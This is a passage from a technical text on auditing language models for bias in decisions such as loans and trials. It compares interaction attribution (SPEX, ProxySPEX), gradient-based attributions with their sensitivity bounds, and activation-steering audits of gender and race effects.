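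*f* = Σ *F*(*S*) × (the product of *xᵢ* over the parts in *S*)

The numbers *F*(*S*) are called Fourier coefficients. The loan formula *Y* = 0.5 + 0.2*q* + 0.1*o* + 0.1*og* already has this form, with four nonzero coefficients. For on-off variables with equally likely levels, this sum is the same as the variance decomposition, and the square of each coefficient is the variance of that part.

An input of a thousand words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients, so no method can compute them all. SPEX assumes that only a few are large and finds them in three stages. First, it combines eight random patterns into 256 masks. A Fourier transform of the model's 256 outputs gives 256 numbers, each the sum of a huge number of coefficients. If large coefficients are rare, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient.

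The second stage identifies which set of parts that large coefficient belongs to. SPEX reverses a fixed selection of parts in all 256 masks, hiding those that were visible and showing those that were hidden, and scores the masks again. This changes the sign of a coefficient only if its set contains an odd number of the reversed parts. After 20 to 55 different reversals, the pattern of signs identifies the set. The selections come from an error-correcting code, so SPEX can still identify the set when the smaller coefficients in the same sum make some of the signs wrong.

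SPEX does this with three different groups of 256 masks. In the third stage, it subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other sums containing that coefficient. This may expose more large coefficients, so SPEX repeats the search until it finds no more. It uses 16,128 masks for the shortest inputs and 43,008 for inputs of about 1,000 to 2,000 parts. With 14 parts or fewer, testing every combination takes fewer calls.

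Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness, which is *R*² on 10,000 new random masks. They compared SPEX with LIME, a common method that gives each part a separate weight and ignores interactions:

| Task and model | Parts | Masks | SPEX | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, DistilBERT | 8–15 words | 16,000–22,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| | 128–255 words | 31,000–35,000 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
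| | 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about several articles, Llama-3.2-3B | 8–15 sentences | 16,000–22,000 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| | 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Calculations from a text, Llama-3.2-3B | 512–1,023 words | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

SPEX was more faithful in every row, but its advantage was smaller for long inputs. For the longest reviews it found only 82 coefficients on average, so most of the words did not appear in the surrogate. Those words may still have had an effect, since the surrogate left almost 30% of the variance unexplained.

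Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of calls by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a large interaction among three parts usually comes with large coefficients for some of its pairs and single parts. They checked this on 20 examples each from film reviews and image captions. When they removed one part at a time from the largest interactions, the coefficient of the remaining set was also among the largest more than 80% of the time.

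ProxySPEX scores random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees added one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then computes the trees' exact Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 are enough to match the faithfulness of the full set. On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls, though total time fell only by a factor of about three to five.

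Butler and colleagues tested inputs of *n* = 60 to 512 parts with between 2*n*log₂*n* and 8*n*log₂*n* masks, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 masks for 100 parts. For a thousand words, even the low end of that range would be about 20,000 masks, twice as many model runs as Morris screening with ten repetitions. But the auditor learns which words interact. If the masks hide each word half the time, the squared coefficients of all the sets that contain a word also add up to that word's total index times the variance.

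Both methods can do poorly when their assumptions do not hold. Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that few interactions in language models were large and most were close to zero, but it examined only 20 inputs per combination of model and data set. ProxySPEX did poorly on an artificial function made of ten five-part interactions and no smaller ones. A decision tree splits on one input at a time, so it has no good basis for choosing its first split when no single input has an effect on average, as in the earlier example where the output is the product of gender and ethnicity.

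Simpler methods are sometimes enough. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the components that Llama-3.1-8B needs for maths problems. A method that ignores interactions between components did about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500, though the original ProxySPEX experiments on such components used 5,000.

The interactions that SPEX finds are also hard to verify. For the questions about several articles, Kang and colleagues compared the interactions with sentences that people marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that those annotations only list sentences, while SPEX reports logical combinations. A match therefore shows that SPEX found the right sentences, but not that it combined them correctly.

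### Removing a phrase or replacing it

SPEX measures what happens when part of a prompt disappears. An auditor who wants to know whether the decision depends on the officer's opinion has to test what happens when the officer says something else. Consider two loan models that receive a file with the comment "I think we should refuse":

| Model | Score without a comment | Score with "refuse" | Score with "approve" | Change after removal | Change after replacement |
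|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |

Model A gives a lower score whenever there is a comment, whatever opinion it expresses. Model B's score changes only if the opinion is favourable. Masking an unfavourable comment would flag model A and clear model B, although only model B's score depends on the officer's opinion. Similarly, hiding the name Maria compares her with an applicant without a name, not with Thomas.

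Masking can still expose a real defect. Kang and colleagues gave models a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The text adds that pulling it may cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly 11.8% of the time with that sentence and 20.8% of the time without it. The sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever, so it should have made the correct answer easier, but including it lowered accuracy. The test doesn't show how the model would have responded to a different sentence in the same place.

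Random masks also produce unnatural prompts. They hide about half of the words, so the model receives around 500 scattered words of a thousand-word file. Hiding a "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The coefficients describe the model's average response to such fragments, which may differ from its response to a complete file.

An on-off variable can represent any two levels, so the mathematics doesn't require masks. An auditor could write two versions of each sentence, such as "I think we should refuse" and "I think we should approve", and use a variable to select which one appears. Every prompt would then be readable, and the coefficients would measure how much the decision depends on the sentences' content. But someone would have to write and check an alternative for every sentence.

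### False alarms

If an auditor tests 1,000 factors at the 5% level and none has an effect, about 50 will appear significant. Suppose instead that ten factors have a real effect and each test has 80% power. The auditor will then flag about eight real effects and 50 false ones, so 86% of the findings will be wrong. Testing every pair of factors for interactions would produce even more false alarms, about 25,000, because 1,000 factors form 499,500 pairs.

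With 1,000 factors, dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, as in the 12-factor example, requires a *p*-value below 0.00005. Detecting a gap of 3.7 percentage points near 50% approval then takes about 8,800 unpaired answers per level, compared with 2,900 for a single test. If the auditor again varies all the factors at once, the same answers, about 17,500 in total, can be used to test all 1,000 average gaps. This takes far fewer answers than estimating 1,000 total indices, but it misses factors like expertise that act only through interactions.

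A less strict correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged factors that have no effect. In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the auditor sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold of 5% times its position in the list, divided by the number of tests. The auditor then finds the last *p*-value that is at or below its threshold and flags its factor and all those earlier in the list. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the flagged factors will be false alarms. This is good enough for choosing which factors to investigate, but someone who accuses a bank of using a particular factor needs stronger evidence about that factor.

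Auditors can also test in two stages, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with the concepts they screened. A lenient first test keeps most of the real effects, and a stricter second test removes the false alarms. The second test has to use new answers, because the first one selects factors whose gaps chance has exaggerated. With 2,900 answers per level, a factor with no effect passes the 5% significance threshold only if its measured gap is at least 2.6 points. Every false alarm therefore looks like a substantial bias until the auditor retests it.

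## Gradient attributions and their relation to variance shares

Finding influential words in a long file by swapping or masking them usually takes thousands of model calls. An auditor who has the model's weights can instead compute a gradient, which gives a score for every token of a prompt in one run. These scores are called attributions because each represents how much one part of the input contributed to one output.

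### From tokens to gradients

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the model calculates with. Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096 numbers per token. The decision score is a function of all these numbers, and the gradient is the list of the score's slopes, one for each number. If the slope for one number is 0.3, raising that number by 0.001 raises the score by about 0.0003.

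To get one score per token, the auditor has to combine thousands of slopes. With plain gradients, the auditor measures their overall size, for example by adding up their absolute values. This score shows how strongly the decision reacts to small changes in the token's embedding, but not in which direction. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) adds up these token scores to score whole passages.

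Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the token's embedding and adds up the products. The sum estimates how much the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, so it can be positive or negative.

Integrated gradients use slopes from many points instead of one. The auditor chooses a baseline input *b*, moves in a straight line from *b* to the real input *x*, and averages the slope along the way. The attribution of the embedding number *xⱼ* is

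*IGⱼ* = (*xⱼ* − *bⱼ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*xⱼ*(*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*)) d*α*

Here *f* is the decision score, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The attributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over a few points.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, compute integrated gradients with 20 points and a baseline of repeated end-of-text tokens. Their attributions therefore explain how a prompt differs from a row of these tokens, which would not occur as an input in real loan decisions. An auditor could instead use the same file with the opposite opinion as the baseline, if both versions have the same number of tokens. The attributions would then add up to the gap in the swap test. Two ordinary model calls also give that gap,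 so integrated gradients only add a way to divide it among the tokens.

This division depends on the baseline. In the three-factor loan example, with each factor varying continuously between −1 and +1, the prompt with a strong application, a favourable opinion and claimed expertise scores 0.9. If the baseline reverses all three factors, integrated gradients attribute 0.4 to the application, 0.2 to the opinion and 0 to expertise. Expertise gets 0 because its slope rises from −0.1 to +0.1 along the path and averages zero, even though removing the claim of expertise would lower the score from 0.9 to 0.7. If the baseline differs from the prompt only in expertise, the attribution to expertise is 0.2.

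Gradients take little computation. A forward pass computes the score, and a backward pass then applies the chain rule through the same calculations in reverse to get the slopes for all tokens at once. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so finding the slopes for a thousand-word file takes about as much as three model calls. For the same file, integrated gradients with 20 points take about as much as 60 calls, and Morris screening with ten repetitions needs about 10,000.

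However, the auditor needs the weights, which the providers of most commercial models keep private. The score also has to be differentiable, so it can be the probability or log-odds of "approve" but not a sampled "approve" or "refuse".

### Why a single gradient can mislead

Suppose the log-odds of approval are 5 without the officer's opinion and −5 with it. The probability of approval then falls from 0.993 to 0.007, a drop of 0.99. At a probability *p*, the slope of the probability with respect to the log-odds is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0066 without the opinion. Multiplying this slope by the change of −10 gives a predicted drop of only 0.07. The prediction is too small because the curve is nearly flat at the starting point, and the slope there does not reflect the steep part further on, a problem called saturation.

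Using log-odds as the score removes the problem in this example, but parts of the network before the output can saturate too. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that a slope can be exactly zero even though a larger change alters the output. Their method adds second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes. In the loan example, including the second derivative raises the predicted drop to 0.39, but the real drop is 0.99. Integrated gradients give the full drop when the other prompt is the baseline.

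Gradients are harder to interpret for text than for numerical inputs. An embedding halfway between "approve" and "refuse" doesn't correspond to any token, so a gradient describes the model's response to inputs that nobody can type. To estimate the effect of replacing one token with another, the auditor can take the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the two embeddings. Replacing that difference with a direction that represents a concept gives the slope along that concept. But both calculations use the gradient at only one point, so the estimated effect of a replacement is wrong under saturation.

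Signed attributions can also cancel. If "should" gets +0.2 and "refuse" gets −0.2, the phrase appears to have no effect. The same happens across files if a name raises some scores and lowers others. Absolute values can't cancel, but they give almost every token a positive score, so long phrases get larger totals than short ones. An auditor who uses absolute values should compare the officer's comment with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

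Gradients also miss effects that pass through a model's reasoning. Each token of the reasoning is sampled, and a gradient can't pass through a random choice between tokens, so the auditor can only compute the gradient of the verdict with the reasoning held fixed. Suppose the officer's opinion raises the chance that the reasoning calls the applicant's income unstable from 10% to 80%, and the model refuses only and always when the reasoning says this. The opinion then raises the refusal rate by 70 percentage points, but it has no effect when the reasoning is held fixed.

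Walker and Ewetz try to recover this indirect influence. They compute attributions for every generated token, including its dependence on earlier generated tokens, then multiply the influences along each path back to the prompt. They tested the method on maths problems with irrelevant sentences added, and measured what fraction of the necessary sentences received roughly their fair share of attribution. When the attributions came from replacing sentences, this fraction rose from 0.19–0.26 to 0.42–0.44 across four models. With integrated gradients, it rose from 0.55 to 0.64 on the smaller Llama model but fell slightly on two of the other three.

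The method also sets negative influences to zero. It follows only the reasoning the model wrote, so it can't show what the model would have written if the officer had said something else. To find that out, the auditor has to change the prompt and generate the reasoning again.

### From squared gradients to total indices

For numerical inputs, averaging squared gradients over many points gives an upper bound on the total index. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, study the average

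*νᵢ* = E[(∂*Y*/∂*Xᵢ*)²]

Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling, and averaging over the full range of all inputs makes the measure global.

The bound comes from the Poincaré inequality, which means roughly that a function with small slopes must stay close to a constant (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2018, *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*). For an input that is uniform on [0, 1], the variance of a function is at most 1/π², or 0.101, times its mean squared slope. For example, *f*(*x*) = *x* has a slope of 1 everywhere, so its variance can be at most 0.101, and its actual variance is 1/12, or 0.083.

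To extend this to many inputs, first fix all of them except *Xᵢ*. The score then depends on *Xᵢ* alone, so the inequality applies. Averaging both sides over the settings of the other inputs turns the left side into the numerator of the total index and the right side into *νᵢ*/π². Dividing by the variance of the score gives

*STᵢ* ≤ *νᵢ* / (π² Var(*Y*))

This argument requires independent inputs. *On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions* (Heredia, 2026) extends such bounds to independent groups of inputs, where inputs in the same group may depend on each other.

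The mean squared gradient gives a useful bound on the variance in the case where a single gradient failed. Suppose a numerical input, uniform on [0, 1], moves the log-odds linearly from 5 to −5. The mean squared slope of the probability is 1.67, so the variance is at most 0.169, which is close to the true value of 0.151.

Lamboni and colleagues tested the bound on a function of 20 inputs with various distributions, each of which has its own constant in place of 1/π². These are five of the inputs:

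| Input | Total index | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.173 | 0.209 |
| 3 | 0.165 | 7.981 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 1.526 |
| 9 | 0.192 | 0.230 |
| 11 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

A small bound is enough to dismiss an input, as with input 11, but an input with a large bound may still matter little. A bound of 7.981 is uninformative because no share of the variance can exceed 1. Input 5 has the second-largest bound but only the ninth-largest total index. *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Heredia, Joulin and Roustant, 2024) tightens the bounds by weighting the squared slopes differently across the input's range, and also derives lower bounds from derivatives.

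Roustant and colleagues suggest dismissing an input if its bound is below, say, 5%. That threshold is too high for a fairness audit, because a large gap between groups can account for much less than 5% of the variance.

How much computation the bound saves depends on how the auditor computes the slopes. Lamboni and colleagues estimated them by changing each input slightly and rerunning the function, which took 210,000 runs. This saved almost nothing, since one estimate of the total indices took 220,000. They could have computed the slopes for all 20 inputs with 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes, and a thousand inputs would take the same number of passes.

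### Why the bound fails for text

A factor with two levels has no slope, only a difference *d* between the two scores in each swap test. If the levels are equally likely, replacing the slope with *d*/2 turns the inequality into an equality. The average of (*d*/2)² is then the numerator of the total index, as in the earlier formula for swap tests. In the three-factor example, this average is 0.02 for the officer's opinion, and dividing it by the variance of 0.06 gives the total index of 0.333.

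Gradients at the embeddings of real prompts don't have this property. Suppose half of the files contain no opinion and have log-odds of 5, while the other half contain one and have log-odds of −5. If the log-odds change at a constant rate along the path between the two versions, the slope of the probability is −0.066 at both ends. Squaring this gives 0.0044, and dividing by π² gives a supposed upper limit of 0.00045 on the variance. The actual variance is 0.243, more than 500 times as large, because the probability changes mostly in the middle of the path, where there are no real prompts.

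Roustant and colleagues consider an input that is uniform on the two intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. A function can equal 0 on the first interval, rise in the gap and equal 1 on the second. Its slope is then zero at every possible input, but its value still varies, so multiplying the slopes by a larger constant can't give a bound on its variance. An auditor therefore can't conclude from small gradients on a sample of real prompts that a factor has little effect, however large the sample.

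Gradients at blends of the two prompts' embeddings give an upper bound on the squared gap between the model's outputs, because that squared gap is never larger than the mean squared slope along the path between the embeddings. But running the model on both prompts gives the gap directly.

### Limits of complete attributions

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can tell from an attribution how a model responds when one input changes near a given example. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up one function per input, each input gets the attribution of its own function. Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP, which applies Shapley's rule to a single prediction.

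According to the theorem, these attributions can be no better than random guessing for model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks. For any test based on them, the worst-case rate of correct alarms and the worst-case rate of correct all-clears add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also reaches. The proof constructs a model that behaves in any chosen way near the example, then reshapes it further away until the input gets any chosen attribution. Two models can therefore give the input the same attribution even though only one of them responds to it near the example.

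The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they don't use a distant baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients correctly detect whether a model responds to a small enough change. Swapping "approve" for "refuse" may be far too large a change for this result to hold.

To test whether trained networks behave better than a worst-case theorem implies, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, including one of credit approvals, and moved inputs by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients were sometimes much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

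The theorem is about changes near one example, so it doesn't rule out using integrated gradients to divide the gap in output between two specific prompts. It also assumes continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues write that the proof would carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few values, which leaves out factors with only two levels. They recommend instead evaluating the model repeatedly on changed inputs, as a swap test does.

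### Tests of attributions

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two sanity checks, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises. The first replaces the model's weights with random numbers, and the second trains the model on shuffled labels. An attribution that hardly changes fails the check, because it can't be explaining what the model learned. Two popular methods for images, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the first check. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that a method can pass both checks and still be useless for a particular task. Later work cited in *Playing the network backward* (2026) makes failure less conclusive too, by showing that some similarity scores stay high after randomisation because patterns from the input survive it.

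Recent tests on language models compare attributions with random scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) uses each word's score as the probability of keeping it, sets the embeddings of the other words to zero, and measures how much the model's output changes. Earlier versions of this test let some methods keep more words than others. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and plain gradients kept 21, so random scores looked better. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words.

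Huang and Chan ran the corrected test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with five data sets. When they kept the high-scoring words, plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients all preserved the output better than random scores did. When they removed those words, the three methods beat random scores on one model but did about the same or slightly worse on the other. The advantages appeared only when the test kept or removed more than half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed the extra context or the methods had ranked the top words wrongly.

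Pramanik and colleagues tested whether attributions point to the right part of a text. They joined a passage from a story to a passage containing the answer to a science question, then subtracted the attribution on the story from the attribution on the words marked as supporting the answer. Integrated gradients had a negative result on all four models, which means the method gave more weight to the irrelevant story than to the marked words. However, the test counts every word of the story but only the marked words of the science passage, so a method that spread its scores evenly would probably also get a negative result.

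Walker and Ewetz deleted sentences in order of attribution and measured how quickly the original answer became less probable. On questions that require several steps, integrated gradients did worse than replacing one sentence at a time. With Llama 3 8B, the average remaining probability was 0.47 for integrated gradients and 0.34 for replacement (lower is better). The comparison favours replacement because it scores sentences by nearly the same operation as the test. But an audit also measures what happens when the text changes, so the result still counts against relying on gradients alone.

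### A Taylor expansion of prompt sensitivity

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use gradients to explain why prompts with the same meaning get different answers. They compare the hidden states of two prompts, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer. If *g* is the gradient of the log probability of an answer and Δ*h* is the difference between the hidden states, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

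Δlog *p* ≈ *g* · Δ*h*, and so |Δlog *p*| ≤ ‖*g*‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖

The second step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which says that the product of two lists can't exceed the product of their lengths.

Liu and Chu tested eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters, using twelve prompt templates on 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice data sets. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradients shrank, but the product of distance and gradient grew. Liu and Chu conclude that these models push equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them the way an image classifier groups pictures of the same kind.

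The inequality holds only to first order, so the actual change can exceed the limit. In the saturation example, with the log-odds as the hidden state, the gradient of the log probability is 0.0067 and the distance is 10. Their product, the supposed limit, is 0.067, but the log probability falls by 5. A large limit also doesn't prove that the outputs differ much. However, Liu and Chu find that, within each family of models, those with larger limits tend to be more sensitive to the template.

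They also replaced one prompt's hidden state with the other's partway through the model. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through, to 1.06 halfway, and to 0.73 at three quarters. Some of this decline is expected in any model, because replacing the final hidden state would make the two outputs identical.

A logit is the number a model gives a token before turning it into a probability. In their last experiment, Liu and Chu fitted a regression that predicts the logit of the correct answer from the template and the question, then computed how much of the variance each explained. The template explained more than the question in all models except the two smallest versions of GPT-2.

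This doesn't mean that the wording affects the models' decisions more than the question does. If a template adds 3 to the logits of A, B, C and D, it causes a lot of variance in the logits but leaves the choice among the four unchanged. The templates probably do cause such shifts, because some end with "Answer:", which makes a letter a more likely next token, while others end with the last option. Log-odds between two answers would suit an audit better, because they remove shifts that affect both answers equally.

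### Using gradients to find candidates

Gradients are most useful when an auditor doesn't know what to test. A swap test covers only the factors that someone thought of, but a backward pass scores every token, including a postcode or a job title that nobody suspected. The scores also describe a single application. A bank answering a complaint from a rejected applicant needs to know what influenced that decision, which a share of variance across thousands of applications doesn't show. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) adds that methods which trace a model's internal mechanisms in detail need much more computation and are more closely tied to one architecture.

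Researchers already use gradients to select tokens for further work. *GrAInS* (2025) builds steering vectors from the most influential tokens. It found integrated gradients to be the most reliable of the gradient methods it tested.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a modified form of gradient times input to look for the causes of models' mistakes. They attributed the difference between the logits of a wrong token and a correct one, which equals the log-odds between the two. The method could be run on prompts of about 12,000 tokens, but it gave useful clues in only some cases. It also needs a clear pair of tokens to compare, which they found for only 17% to 41% of the mistakes, depending on the benchmark. A loan audit avoids this difficulty if the model answers directly, because the tokens to compare, "approve" and "refuse", are known in advance.

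For a thousand-word file, an auditor could compute the gradient of the log-odds, choose the 50 highest-scoring words and run a swap test on each. This takes about 54 calls' worth of computation instead of the 1,001 calls needed to swap every word once. The auditor should also swap a random sample of the low-scoring words, since saturation may have given an important word a low score.

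## Changing a concept inside the model instead of in the prompt

An auditor who tests for gender bias with a prompt has to indicate gender with a label, a name or a pronoun, and that choice can determine the result. Cyberey and colleagues propose changing gender inside the model instead. For each token, a model computes a list of numbers at each layer, called activations. Some directions in the space of these activations seem to correspond to concepts. For example, moving the activations along a gender direction can make the model continue a text as if it were about a woman or a man. Researchers call such a direction a steering vector, because adding it to the activations steers the output.

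### How the audit works

The researchers first extracted the vector with a method from their earlier paper, *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025). For gender, they used sentences that ChatGPT had written to reflect gender stereotypes. They scored each sentence from −1 to 1 by the difference between the probabilities the model gave to femaleness and maleness. They then subtracted the average activation of neutral sentences from each sentence's activation and averaged the results, using the scores as weights. This gave one candidate vector per layer, and they used a second set of sentences to choose among them. For race, they used sentences in African American Language and White Mainstream English, two dialects of American English.

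The auditor then sets the applicant's gender to "unknown" in the prompt and changes the activations at the chosen layer while the model runs. If *h* is an activation and *u* is the direction of the vector, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* − *ρu* + *λku*

Here *ρ* is how far the activation already lies along the direction, measured from the neutral average. Subtracting *ρu* moves the activation to a neutral point. The last term then moves it by a strength *λ*, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine), with *k* setting the scale. Suppose *k* = 2 and *λ* = 1. An activation that starts 3 units towards the feminine end and one that starts 1 unit towards the masculine end both end up 2 units towards the feminine end.

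Cyberey and colleagues do this for every token, at eleven strengths from −1 to 1, and fit a straight line to the decision scores. The slope is the sensitivity. If the probability of "Bad" falls steadily from 0.40 at strength −1 to 0.30 at strength 1, the slope is −0.05, or −5 percentage points per unit of strength.

This slope lies between a local and a global measure. It estimates a derivative in one direction, as a gradient at a single prompt does, but it covers the whole range of the concept and averages over many files. However, it doesn't divide the variance among factors, and opposite effects on different applicants can cancel, as in an average gap. The slope is also zero if the model penalises clearly feminine and clearly masculine applicants equally. An auditor could prevent cancellation between applicants by fitting a line to each file and averaging the squared slopes. If all strengths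 are equally likely and the responses are straight lines, a third of that average is the numerator of the concept's total index.

### What steering found

Cyberey and colleagues applied the method to credit scoring, criminal trials, university admissions and medical exam questions. They used three general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with models adapted to law, finance and medicine. For credit scoring, they compared steering with two kinds of swap test. The figures are percentage points in the probability of "Bad", and a negative number means that the model rated women as lower risks:

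| Model | Gender label | Strongly gendered names | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B (finance) | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

The first vector comes from the stereotype sentences. The second comes from texts that people wrote about their own and other racial identities, in a data set that also records the writers' gender. (Another table in the paper gives the label and second-vector figures for Qwen2.5-7B the other way round.)

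Cyberey and colleagues argue that the results with names show steering detects a real risk that the gender label misses. The names' positions along the gender vector also correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the share of girls among the babies given each name. But the gap for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 4.26 to 1.26 points when they added names for which up to 10% of bearers were of the other sex. Those names are still clearly gendered, so something other than gender may have contributed to the larger gap for names given almost exclusively to one sex.

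The figures also have different scales. A swap test gives the difference between women and men, while the slope gives the change for one unit of *λ*, half of the range. If the response is a straight line, moving Llama-3.1-8B from the masculine to the feminine end lowers the score by about 10.2 points, twice the slope. The similarity between the slope of −5.11 and the name-swap result of −4.26 is therefore not evidence that steering and names measure the same effect.

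In the trial task, the only evidence was a sentence the defendant had said, and the model had to convict or acquit. The auditors varied race through the dialect of the sentence, through a label such as "a Black man", and through steering. A positive number means more convictions of Black defendants:

| Model | Dialect | Race label | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
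| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B (law) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

The two vectors agree on the direction of the bias in every model, which Cyberey and colleagues count in favour of steering. But both vectors contradict the result with the race label in every model. The vectors could agree because they share the same unwanted associations, and the researchers had no equivalent of the name test to check this. If a real file states the defendant's race, the result with the label is the relevant one. The size of the slope can also depend on the vector. Saul-7B's two vectors came from different layers and had different scales, so an auditor with a limit of 5 points would fail the model with one vector and pass it with the other.

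On admissions and medical questions, most gaps were below 1 point with either method, so steering doesn't always find a large bias. It can also find a smaller bias than prompting does. When the admissions prompt stated the applicant's gender and race as well as the name, Qwen2.5-7B favoured Black applicants by 3.18 points, but steering with the two race vectors produced gaps of only 0.88 and 0.14 points.

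### Checking the influence of other inputs

Steering towards a gender might also change how the model uses the rest of the file. To test this, Cyberey and colleagues computed first-order Sobol' indices, the share of the variance in the output that each input causes by itself, with and without steering. In credit scoring, steering changed the five largest indices in each model by at most 0.01. Adding the gender label changed them by up to 0.02, and adding names changed them by up to 0.07. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, names raised the index of the applicant's checking account from 0.15 to 0.22.

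The results for admissions were less favourable. In Ministral-8B, one race vector lowered the index of the applicant's grades from 0.63 to 0.58, while names lowered it only to 0.60.

A large change in these indices would reveal a problem, but a small change doesn't rule one out. The index squares each effect, so it would stay the same if steering reversed the effect of credit history, so that a good one counted against applicants. It is also a share, so it would stay the same if steering halved the effect of every input. First-order indices also miss interactions, so steering could make savings matter more for unemployed applicants and less for employed ones without changing the index for savings. The researchers averaged the indices over strengths from 0 to 1, which leaves out the masculine half of the range.

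The indices are also not exact shares of the variance. The 1,000 credit profiles don't contain every combination of inputs, and some inputs, such as age and housing, are correlated. The five largest indices for Fin-Llama3-8B add up to 1.15, which is impossible for independent inputs, so correlations or estimation errors must have inflated them. Comparing the indices with and without steering is still useful because both sets come from the same profiles. For a more direct check, an auditor could compare each file's score at the neutral point with its score without steering.

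### Whether the vector represents the concept

Steering may produce activations that no real prompt would produce. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this on two simple language tasks, including putting verbs into the past tense. It measured the natural change in activation as the distance between prompts with correct examples and prompts with the same answers shuffled. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. At full length, they had 54% of the effect of copying the correct prompt's activations into all the later layers in Qwen, and 82% in Llama. When shortened to the natural length, they had less than 2% of that effect in both models.

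These vectors did not represent gender or race, and the scale *k* in the audit limits the problem. Cyberey and colleagues calculate *k* by dividing the range of the sentences' positions along the vector by the range of their scores, leaving out extreme values. But *λ* can still move activations beyond the positions they observed. If the sentences had scores from −0.5 to 0.5 and positions from −4 to 4, *k* would be 8. Setting *λ* to 1 would then move every activation to 8, twice as far as the sentences reached. An auditor can avoid this by putting names into the loan files, measuring where the activations lie along the vector, and limiting *λ* to values that keep activations within that range.

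A straight line between two natural activations can also pass outside the region of natural activations. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes steering a model that predicts numbers around 300 halfway towards predicting numbers around 700. The straight path made the predictions too spread out, while a curved path through natural activations kept them close to the intended distribution around 500. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses curved paths for the same reason.

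Some concepts may need more than one direction. Nguyen and Tan (2025) created the admissions task that Cyberey and colleagues adapted, in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They searched for the part of the activations that encodes an applicant's race, and got the best results with 500 of 2,048 dimensions in Gemma 2B and 1,000 of 3,072 in Llama 3.2 3B. Averaging out racial differences in this part reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%, but changing the prompt template could make the method fail.

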